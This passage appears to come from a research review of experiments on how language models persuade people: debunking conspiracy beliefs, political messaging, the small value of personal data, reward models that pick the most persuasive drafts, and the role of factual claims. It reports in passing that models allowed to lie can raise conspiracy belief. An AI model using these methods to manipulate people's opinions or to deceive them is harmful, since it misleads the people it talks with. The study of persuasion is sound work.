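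Costello and colleagues also analysed which persuasive strategies GPT-4 used. Only strategies that relied on reasoning helped to explain, statistically, why people's beliefs changed. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random, and a model may use more reasoning with people who are already open to it. Most people who felt persuaded also credited the AI's rational approach and its evidence.

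The researchers conclude that the conversations work mainly through factual counterarguments that address each person's specific reasons. The experiment is good evidence that facts matter, but much weaker evidence that they have to address each person's reasons. When the researchers kept the AI from using counterevidence, they removed facts that could be given to any believer as well as those chosen for the individual.

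In the original study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 claims by GPT-4 Turbo and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments, and the conversations did not significantly reduce their belief. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo had no good evidence against a true theory, but there were too few such participants to be confident. Persuasion doesn't require accuracy, however. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie can also raise belief in conspiracy theories.

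### Telling people they are wrong

A person who knows that an AI is trying to debunk their theory can guess what answer the researchers hope for. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, included a control group that helps with this problem. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. As before, participants described their belief and their evidence for it.

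One group then talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk the theory. A second group talked with it about working from home. The third only read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it.

| Debunking conversation compared with | Extra fall in confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about working from home | 13.1 pp | 10.5 to 15.7 pp |
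| Statement that the belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory | 9.3 pp | 6.4 to 12.1 pp |

The difference between the two figures suggests that the statement alone reduced confidence by about 4 pp and the conversation by the remaining 9 pp, some 70% of the total. Rabb and colleagues argue that participants who wanted to please the researchers would also have guessed from the statement what the researchers wanted, so the large effect of the conversation must be mostly real. This is a good argument, though several rounds of rebuttal probably put more pressure on people than one statement does.

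The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The people who read the statement received no facts, so the 9-percentage-point difference combines the effect of seeing evidence with any additional effect of seeing evidence that addresses a person's own reasons for their belief.

The effect was smaller for the most conspiratorial quarter of participants and for those who disliked Jews more. On average, the conversation did not change how favourably participants saw Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the conversation about working from home.

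This change in belief faded more than the one in the original study. Rabb and colleagues contacted everyone again about five weeks later, and 896 people responded. In the debunking group, average confidence was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the fall remained. But the control group had also become less confident by then, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the effect remained.

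The 49% estimate is based on how well the immediate change in each person's rating predicted the change five weeks later. People's ratings vary somewhat even when their opinions are stable, and this noise makes an effect look less durable than it is, so 49% may be too low. It is still hard to reconcile with the original study, where the effect hardly faded in two months. The two studies used different models, conspiracy theories and statistical methods, any of which could explain the difference.

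### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

People might also accept corrections from an AI because it seems to have no political side, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 955 people, of whom 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone talked with GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. They also had it write in a more human style for some participants.

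Neither change made a significant difference. Confidence fell by about 10 percentage points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The deception worked reasonably well. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Accounting for these suspicions did not change the result. The study had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the fall may have happened anyway, but confidence barely changed in the control groups of the other experiments.

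Ballot and colleagues got a different result. They told some participants that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Everyone was actually talking to Claude, which followed the same instructions throughout. Confidence fell by 13.8 percentage points more than in the control group when people thought they were talking to a human, compared with 7.9 points when they knew it was an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may have become warier of AI since the earlier study, especially on health topics.

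However, they had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They could not do the same in the AI group, because people there were told the truth about their partner. The two groups were therefore no longer fully comparable, and the people left in the "human" group may have been more trusting in general. By a rough calculation, if the 87 people were added back and their beliefs had not changed at all, the "human" label's lead would shrink from 5.9 pp to less than 2 pp.

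Whichever study is right, calling the source an AI did not make the conversations more effective, so the apparent neutrality of a machine can't be the reason they work.

### Many reasons for one belief

The best argument for replying to each person individually is that believers give so many different reasons that no leaflet of reasonable length could answer them all. Rabb and colleagues counted the claims participants made for each theory. For example, 112 people discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are deliberately replacing white Christians with other groups. Only one claim was made by more than twenty of them, and 60% of the claims were each made by just one person. For the other five theories, that share was between 31% and 53%.

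But changing someone's mind may not require answering their particular claim. Suppose three people believe NASA faked the moon landings. One thinks the flag in the film is waving in the wind, another wonders why the photographs show no stars, and the third distrusts the government. A model could address each point separately, but it could also tell all three people that an Indian spacecraft has photographed the landing sites from orbit, which counts against the theory whatever their reasons for believing it.

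Answering people's reasons might even keep a model from making its best argument. Dollman tried DebunkBot on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and found it too reactive because it kept debating on the believer's terms. He found its reply most convincing after he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. This is one person's impression of one conversation, but tailoring to traits may have had a similar effect in Hackenburg and Margetts's messages on China and NATO.

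A further clue from the original study is that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo also reduced belief in conspiracy theories other than the one being debunked. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first study about 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversations. Among the theories that each person had believed at the start, excluding the one they had discussed, average confidence fell by 9.4 pp in the debunking group and 3.3 pp in the control group. This difference of about 6 pp was still 5.3 pp two months later.

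Belief in these other theories fell even though participants had not told the model why they believed them, so the model can't have caused the drop by answering their reasons. Participants may have become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general, or they may have wanted their answers to look consistent.

The effect on the theory people did discuss was nearly three times as large. Part of the difference presumably comes from hearing evidence about that theory, and part may come from hearing answers to their own reasons for believing it. Earlier research supports the first explanation. According to PsyPost, a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz found that interventions worked better when their arguments addressed the specific beliefs researchers then measured. For example, arguments against vaccine myths reduced belief in vaccine conspiracies but would probably do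 little to reduce belief in other theories. A generic message can also address the right theory, as long as its writer knows which one the reader believes.

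## Does answering a person's own reasons count as personalization?

Even a model with no personal data learns about people during a conversation from what they write. Suppose Maria, the retired nurse with doubts about heat pumps, talks with a model that was given neither her profile nor her opinions. Its opening message is a generic argument about energy bills. After she replies that her neighbour's heat pump failed in a cold snap, the model can answer that point as well as if a researcher had put it in the prompt.

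This affects how to read the best estimate of what personalization adds, the 0.43 percentage points (pp) from Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. The model answered people's messages whether or not it had data about them, so the estimate leaves out whatever the answering was worth. In full,

value of individual information = value of advance data + value of replying

The 0.43 pp measures only the effect of giving the model personal data in advance. The effect of replying to the person is the difference in persuasion between a conversation without personal data and an equally long, equally informative text that ignores everything the person says. Someone could therefore object that personalization is powerful, and that the experiments missed this because both groups already got most of the benefit from the replies.

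The objection is correct about what the estimate leaves out, but whether that makes the estimate misleading depends on the question. Most fears about microtargeting concern the use of personal data. By this estimate, a law that kept all such data out of chatbots' prompts would reduce their persuasive effect by about 5%, and they would still answer whatever objections people typed. For someone worried about data, answering stated reasons shouldn't count as personalization, just as a canvasser who answers a voter's question on the doorstep isn't microtargeting her. But it should count for someone worried that a campaign could argue individually with millions of people at once, because no leaflet or broadcast can do that.

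The objection is also weaker for static messages. A generic static message contains nothing specific to its reader, and tailoring it to the reader's traits still didn't detectably increase its effect on political opinions. But those experiments tested traits, so they give little evidence about how much addressing a person's own reasons would add.

### Conversation compared with fixed text

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the model instead of talking with it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. These percentages and the differences in percentage points imply the following effects.

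| Model | 200-word message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 7.2 pp | about 10.1 pp | 2.94 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | about 6.9 pp | about 10.5 pp | 3.60 pp |

These differences put a rough ceiling on the value of replying. A conversation has other advantages over a short text, and as long as those do no harm, replying can't add more than about 3 to 3.6 pp. That would be seven or eight times the value of advance data, so the objection may well be right that individual information is most useful in the replies. Even so, about two-thirds of the conversation's effect would remain for a text that can't reply to anyone. (The ceiling would be too low if, for example, long conversations bored people and good replies had to make up for it.)

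The actual effect of replying is probably smaller, because the conversations also took more time and had room for more facts. They lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read. Across the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the model would have had to make ten to twelve more claims in conversation than in the message for claims alone to explain the advantage of conversation. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, so even if the message contained none, the difference would explain only about 1.7 pp. This calculation is rough, because some models made many more claims and the strategies differed in other ways too. It suggests that the number of claims could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it.

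Smaller studies have had trouble detecting an advantage for conversation. Argyle and colleagues found no gain from interaction, but their experiments could not have detected a 41% improvement on effects of about 3 pp. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no significant difference between eight one-message comparisons and four interactive ones (P = 0.525). However, it measured how persuasive models were relative to humans, so any benefit that conversation gives to both would cancel out.

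In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants learned the same five facts about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group (P = 0.012). But these two groups had only 14 people each, and participants judged for themselves how much their opinions had changed. In both groups, 29% said they had become more willing to act.

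### One tailored message

The November 2026 version of *Just the facts* reports a new experiment with 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 either held the usual debunking conversation, wrote a single message tailored to what the person had said, or talked about something unrelated. The single message answered the person's reasons without a conversation.

Compared with the unrelated conversation, the full debunking conversation reduced belief by about 13.1 percentage points and the single message by 10.3. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). The estimated difference is 2.8 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from practically zero to 5.7 points.

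This difference is close to the 2.94 and 3.60 pp in the political experiments. The fixed text in *Just the facts* replied to each person's own reasons, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues describe theirs only as a persuasive message. If conversation were more persuasive mainly because it addressed people's own reasons, a fixed text that answered those reasons should have closed most of the gap. The gap was only somewhat smaller as a share of the conversation's effect, at 21% in *Just the facts* and about 30% in the political experiments. The topics, participants and models all differed, so this is only a hint that conversation has some persuasive effect beyond answering the reasons people give at the start. Part of that effect may come from answering the objections they raise later.

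The same article also has evidence against the idea that people are persuaded simply by the volume of text. In its other experiment, an instruction to be brief cut GPT-4's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18. If each claim had added 0.30 pp, as in the political conversations, removing eight or nine would have reduced the effect by about 2.6 pp. Instead, the brief version did 2.7 pp better, with an interval from 1.5 pp worse to 6.9 pp better. The two teams counted claims differently, and later claims may add much less than early ones. Still, if length matters, it probably matters most when the text is short.

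Knowing people's reasons was not much use without evidence. In the version without counterevidence, GPT-4 still received each person's theory and reasons, but belief fell by only 3.8 pp, compared with 10.9 pp in the standard conversation. (In this newer analysis, then, the effect shrank sharply but did not quite disappear.)

The researchers also checked whether people had stopped believing only a piece of evidence, rather than the theory. The statement that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so someone persuaded that one photograph was fake might lower their rating and still believe in the plot. When the researchers left that evidence out of the statement, ratings fell just as much. Rebutting people's reasons therefore seems to change their minds about the theory itself. But the new experiment again had no group that received a message unrelated to their reasons,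 so we can't tell from the 79% how much the tailoring contributed.

### Conversation compared with a fact sheet

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared debunking conversations with a text that was the same for everyone. In July 2024, 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump, the researchers surveyed 789 Americans, of whom 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event. They assigned half the participants to at least five rounds of conversation with Gemini Pro 1.5 aimed at changing their minds. A quarter read a sheet of 15 facts with citations from news organizations, and the rest debated cats versus dogs with the model. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

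The table gives the extra fall in belief among people who had the debunking conversation, with effects in standard deviations (d) as well.

| Compared with | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about cats and dogs | 7.0 pp (d = 0.38) | 7.5 pp (d = 0.37) |
| Fact sheet | 5.6 pp (d = 0.32) | 6.5 pp (d = 0.35) |

By subtraction, the fact sheets reduced belief by only about 1 percentage point. The conversations reduced it more, and the 95% interval for the difference was 1.5 to 9.7 points in the Trump experiment and 3.4 to 9.5 points in the Kirk experiment.

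The Trump experiment is useful because the shooting happened after the model was trained. The model had no existing rebuttals to draw on, and all its information about the event came from notes in its instructions. Its advantage over 15 checked facts was therefore unlikely to come from having far more information.

Still, a fact sheet is a weak substitute for the best generic message. It listed facts and left readers to draw their own conclusions, whereas the model spent about seven minutes arguing for one. The same sheet also had to address opposite theories, since some Democrats thought the attempt was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job, according to the 2025 version of the study. A persuasive essay against each theory would have been a fairer comparison, and writing one requires knowing what a person believes but not why.

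Some of what the model told people about the Trump shooting would have suited almost anyone. It devoted less of its text to evidence and reasoning than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories (by 9.7 percentage points) and more to urging caution while little was known (by 7.2 points). "It is too early to tell" is a good reply to any theory about a very recent event. If that argument accounted for much of the persuasive effect, a fact sheet that opened with it might have done much better.

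People also quit the conversations more often. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking conversation early, while nobody left the fact sheet. The researchers counted those who quit as not having changed their minds. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the conversation may have worked no better than the fact sheet in that experiment, though it still worked better in the Kirk experiment.

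Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. People who had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second incident. The model can't have caused this by answering their reasons for thinking so, because the conversations took place before the incident. But the Kirk experiment found no comparable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting (P = 0.75), so the conversations may not affect beliefs about later events.

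### Values in addition to reasons

*Dialogues on Democracy* tested whether a model that already has a person's reasons is more persuasive when it also knows their values. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hopkins and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In the "information-tailored" conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received each person's claim, how strongly they believed it and their written reasons. In the "values-tailored" conversations, which only one of the two experiments included, it also received a summary of what the person had written about their values. It was told to fit its arguments to those values without making it obvious that it had seen them.

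Adding people's values to the tailoring did not help. According to the supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy*, belief that fraud had changed the result ended 1.3 pp higher after the values-tailored conversations than after the information-tailored ones (P = 0.56), and people's confidence in their own specific claim ended 2.0 pp higher (P = 0.34). Based on the standard errors, the benefit of adding values could range from −3.9 to +1.2 pp on the first measure and from −4.7 to +0.8 pp on the second. A large benefit is unlikely, but one of 0.43 pp would easily fit the data.

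This does not show that the two methods work equally well. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 3.6 pp. That is nearly the whole effect of the information-tailored conversation, which lowered belief in fraud by 3.7 pp more than the control did.

The control was individual in the same sense as the treatments. In it, the model (GPT-4o in this case) also received the person's claim and reasons, but was told not to use reasoning or counterevidence, so it could do little more than tell people they were wrong. The information-tailored conversation differed from the control by using arguments. Because the model had people's reasons in all three versions, the experiment can't show how much those reasons contributed to persuasion.

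Effects of 3 to 4 percentage points are small compared with those in Costello and colleagues' original conspiracy study. Facts may be able to do better, even on a topic as partisan as election fraud. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information had a substantial and lasting effect where earlier fact-based attempts had failed. Perhaps the conversations needed more facts rather than better knowledge of the person, but no experiment has compared the two treatments.

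### This person's reasons or another person's

Many researchers assume that these conversations work because they answer people's own reasons. For example, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) attributes the fall in conspiracy beliefs to people seeing their own arguments acknowledged and then undermined with facts. Testing this would require giving people the same facts in reply to somebody else's arguments.

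The closest test is *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), which used static text. A language model first asked people about an issue they cared about and identified a belief they described as central to their opinion. Each participant then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against a related belief they had not mentioned, or an irrelevant text. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still there a week later. But the argument against the central belief changed people's overall opinion on the issue more, and for longer.

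This is evidence that it helps to answer the reasons people give. But it has the same weakness as false targeting, because the alternative was an argument about something the person had not raised. A generic message could instead use whichever argument works best on average, and that might be more persuasive than answering a reason that is central but hard to refute.

A better experiment would have three groups. Suppose Maria and Tom both oppose the heat pump subsidy, Maria because her neighbour's heat pump broke down in cold weather and Tom because of the installation cost. A model writes six claims in answer to each of them. In the "own reasons" group, Maria gets the claims about cold weather. In the "other reasons" group, she gets the claims about cost that the model wrote for Tom. Each set of claims would go to one person it fits and one it doesn't, so the quality, length and number of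 claims would be the same in these two groups. In the "best generic" group, she gets the six claims that were most persuasive on average in earlier tests.

However, Maria will bring up her neighbour whichever group she is in. In all three groups, the researchers could let the model acknowledge each of her messages in a sentence but require it to take its arguments from the prepared claims. The idea of varying which concern a chatbot addresses is older than today's models. *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019) proposed comparing counterarguments that addressed a user's concern with ones that ignored it, using a chatbot that could not understand language.

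| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Own reasons beat both alternatives | Answering people individually adds persuasive power |
| Own reasons and best generic tie, and both beat other reasons | Irrelevant arguments are weak, but a good generic message does as well as an individual one |
| All three tie | The facts persuade people whether or not they answer anyone's reasons |

The experiment would be feasible. If final ratings had the same spread as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 16 pp, detecting a difference of 3 pp between two groups would take about 450 people in each, and detecting 1 pp would take about 4,000. The researchers would have to pair people who gave different reasons. If they paired people at random and a third of the pairs shared a main reason, a true difference of 3 pp would appear as 2 pp, and each group would need about 1,000 people.

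## If not knowledge of the reader, what makes a model persuasive?

Besides varying personal information in their political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones, trained some models to persuade, and told models to use different strategies. The table compares the effects of these changes with the gain from personalization.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
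|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 pp |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 pp |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 pp | 0.21 to 1.05 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp | 2.91 to 4.09 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 1.84 to 2.75 pp |
| Personalization | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 pp |

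The comparison is slightly unfair to personalization. The instruction to use facts was the best of seven, and the two versions of GPT-4o happened to differ a lot, whereas 0.43 pp is an average over several methods. But even the best personalization method gained only 0.67 pp.

### Bigger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. They tested 17 models, the largest of which used more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. On average, the persuasive effect was 1.59 pp larger for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, personalization increases the effect about as much as multiplying compute by 1.9.

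That rate may not hold for the best commercial models. Among models post-trained by their developers, the estimated gain was only 0.32 pp per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85 pp. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) or Grok-3 (9.1 pp), although outside estimates put their training compute at roughly 5 and 12 times that of GPT-4o. Developers post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which can hide the effect of size, so the researchers gave ten open-weight models the same post-training. For those models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.83 pp.

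An earlier study of static messages had suggested that size would soon stop mattering. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The researchers assumed that the two larger models had at least 300 billion.)

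The larger models' advantage seemed to come from basic competence. The researchers scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. But size and competence rose together, so their effects are hard to separate by statistical adjustment. The best models already had full marks for competence, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of static messages to reach a ceiling soon.

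The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the persuasive effect rises by a constant amount each time model size is multiplied by ten, and the 2024 figures imply that this amount is about 2.9 percentage points. Returns therefore diminish sharply, since going from 7 to 70 billion parameters gains as much as going from 70 to 700 billion. That doesn't amount to a ceiling, and in the conversations a curve that levelled off predicted the results no better than a straight line.

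### Training a model to persuade

The reward model made the open models more persuasive than a tenfold increase in compute would have. At each turn, it chose from 12 or 20 drafts by predicting how far each would move the participant's opinion by the end of the conversation. If a participant wrote that high-speed rail costs too much, one draft might give the cost of a similar line abroad, another might dispute the participant's figure, and a third might ask what they would spend the money on instead.

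The researchers trained the reward model to predict the final result of each earlier conversation from the first exchange, then from the first two, and so on. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and the participant's rating of the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to rely on quirks of the training data.

The arithmetic is the same as for choosing among ten advertisements. If the drafts' true effects are normally distributed,

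gain per reply = correlation between predicted and true effects × standard deviation of true effects × 1.63

where 1.63 is the average for the highest of 12 independent draws. With 20 drafts it is 1.87, so the extra drafts add only about 15%. More variety among the drafts would help more. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained only 0.63 pp because their drafts resembled one another. A reward model that could also choose between strategies might do better.

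The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, or by 51%. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which probably took about 50 times as much compute to train. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model, which chose the replies people saw, was itself a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's paid service.

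Supervised fine-tuning on successful earlier conversations increased persuasion by only 0.26 pp (−0.17 to 0.69). One likely reason is that conversations often succeed because the participant was easy to persuade that day. The researchers adjusted for starting opinions and demographics when they picked the conversations, but much of the remaining variation in success was probably luck, which a model can't learn from.

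The largest difference in the table, 3.50 pp, was between two versions of GPT-4o. They are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training by OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows what changed, but the newer version made about three times as many factual claims.

### What the model is told to do

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions about strategy. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven with the basic one. The last two columns cover only the third and last experiment, which used the newest models.

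| Instruction | Gain over basic, all experiments | Gain over basic, last experiment | Claims per conversation, last experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 pp | +2.81 pp | 21.8 |
| Any mixture of the strategies | +1.37 pp | +1.87 pp | 12.4 |
| Debating techniques | +1.26 pp | +1.16 pp | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 pp | −0.91 pp | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 pp | −0.80 pp | 6.9 |
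| Moral reframing | −0.78 pp | −1.82 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 pp | −3.47 pp | 2.4 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The two worst strategies required the model to learn the most about the person. In moral reframing, the model was supposed to find out which values mattered to the participant and then present the policy as serving them. In deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigning, it asked open questions, reflected the answers back, and brought in evidence only once it understood the participant's view. Both are forms of personalization in which the model collects the information itself.

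This does not show that understanding people makes a model less persuasive, because the conversations lasted about seven turns, and a model that uses three of them to ask questions has fewer left for arguments. The same trade-off may explain the weak results of Timm and colleagues' personalized debates and Argyle and colleagues' motivational interviews.

The strategies might also work better for people than for models. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this research, contrasts these results with evidence that information is not the main means of persuasion between humans. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that participants may find a model less empathic than a human canvasser. They had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to check whether the models had followed their instructions. In each group, the strategy the model had been told to use scored highest, but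 no human checked the grades.

### Counting facts

The researchers' main explanation for these differences is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "This line would cut the journey to Leeds by half an hour" counts as one claim, and "people deserve better trains" counts as none. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

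Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, so the automatic method seems good enough for comparing large groups of conversations. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which makes fewer claims than the newer models.

The figure of 0.30 pp per claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38 pp) comes from comparing the average number of claims with the average final opinion for each instruction in each round of conversations. The correlation between the two averages was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions.

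The researchers also estimated how much of the difference in persuasion between all their experimental conditions could be explained by the number of claims. They used a machine-learning model to predict the number of claims for each combination of model, training, instruction and personalization. They then compared how well these predictions explained people's final opinions with how well the best available predictions of persuasion did. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

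These percentages measure how much of the variation between conditions the number of claims explains, so they do not mean that facts produce 44% of a model's persuasive effect. If every condition had the same number of claims, that number would explain none of the variation between conditions, even if only facts persuaded people. The percentages also exclude differences between participants, which are much larger than the differences between conditions.

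### More claims or better ones?

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. When they instructed the model to use facts, they also told it to lead with its most compelling evidence, concentrate on things the participant was unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and answer common misconceptions. Any of these tactics could persuade people, and a model that used all of them would make more claims as a by-product.

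The social norms instruction shows that making more claims does not always make a model more persuasive. It told the model to emphasize how many people support a policy and which respected figures endorse it. In the last experiment, the model made nearly eight more claims per conversation with this instruction than with the basic one. At 0.30 pp per claim, that should have increased persuasion by about 2.3 pp, but persuasion was 0.9 pp lower. The mixed strategy produced about the same number of claims as the norms instruction and did 2.8 pp better. A statistic about how many voters support high-speed rail is as easy to check as one about journey times, but it gives a sceptic less reason to change their mind.

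Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. The table shows the last experiment's results when models had the instruction to use facts.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 10.4 pp | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 pp | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 15.4 pp | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 pp | 45% |

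Grok-3 made by far the most claims, yet it was 3.6 percentage points less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o. Its claims were also the least accurate. People may have noticed that some were wrong, been overwhelmed by how many there were, or found them irrelevant.

In a third case, the reward model increased the open models' claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 pp. The actual gain was 2.32 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as support for their explanation, because claims and persuasion rose together. But the extra claims explain only about 15% of the gain, so the reward model must mostly have picked replies that were better in some other way.

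Extra claims also seem to add less persuasion when there are already many. In the first three rounds of conversations, the instruction to use facts added about six claims and increased persuasion by 1.4 to 2.7 pp compared with the basic instruction. In the last round, it added 17 claims but increased persuasion by only 2.8 pp. This could also be because the newer models' extra claims were worse. Either way, a campaign that went from 20 claims to 40 could not rely on gaining 0.30 pp for each one it added.

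This helps explain why the concise debunking conversations in *Just the facts* worked about as well as the longer ones. The concise conversations still contained 18 claims, which probably included the model's best points. Both results would make sense if the first few relevant facts produced most of the persuasive effect.

Facts may also persuade by making a model look expert and impartial. *Just the facts* found that attention and politeness achieve little without evidence, but that doesn't explain why evidence persuades. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus of academic economists in three-round conversations, and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Trust in the source therefore matters, but this doesn't show that stating facts earns that trust.

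Across the eight instructions, participants' agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" correlated 0.90 with persuasion, slightly more than the number of claims did. The researchers used this question to check whether their result depended on how they counted claims, and it didn't. But people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they learned something, so the cause could run in either direction.

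A cleaner test would have a model include several claims in every reply, then delete a random half of the claims before the participant sees it. The remaining claims would be just as relevant on average, and the researchers could add neutral sentences to keep the length the same. Without such a test, the evidence supports the weaker conclusion that relevant information is important, but not that each additional fact has a fixed effect.

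### Taking the facts away

Another approach is to keep the model from using facts and see how persuasive it still is. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this during real election campaigns. Participants in the US, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In some of the Canadian and Polish conversations, the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence.

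Removing facts cut the models' persuasive power by more than half, according to PsyPost. The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. In Canada, conversations in favour of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 points without. Removing facts made no significant difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

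A vote is a noisy measure of persuasion because it is a yes-or-no answer. In the Polish experiment, conversations with facts raised the intended vote for Rafał Trzaskowski by 9.5 points and for Karol Nawrocki by 6.3, with margins of error of 4 to 5 points. The difference between two versions of the conversation is even harder to measure, so the experiment could have missed a large effect of removing the facts.

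One version in the Polish experiment left out personalization, and its effect on vote choice did not differ significantly from that of the standard version. This is weak evidence that personalization is useless, because an experiment that can miss a difference of several points is very unlikely to detect one of 0.43 points.

One result from the same experiment points the other way. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, talking with the model that favoured him rather than his opponent raised people's stated likelihood of voting at all by 4.4 points. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points smaller (1.0 to 9.4), which eliminated it. Perhaps personal information is more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents. But Lin and colleagues found no similar result among Nawrocki's supporters. They made six such comparisons, and in another of them, changing the standard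 version significantly improved turnout intentions, so the result among Trzaskowski's supporters could easily be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also analysed how the models persuaded people, and found that they used relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques. This only describes what the models did, so it can't show that the facts changed people's minds. The versions without facts are a better test of that. Together with *Just the facts*, they suggest that a model needs to give some evidence to be very persuasive, while the comparisons of claim counts suggest that it doesn't need an enormous amount.

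### Do the claims have to be true?

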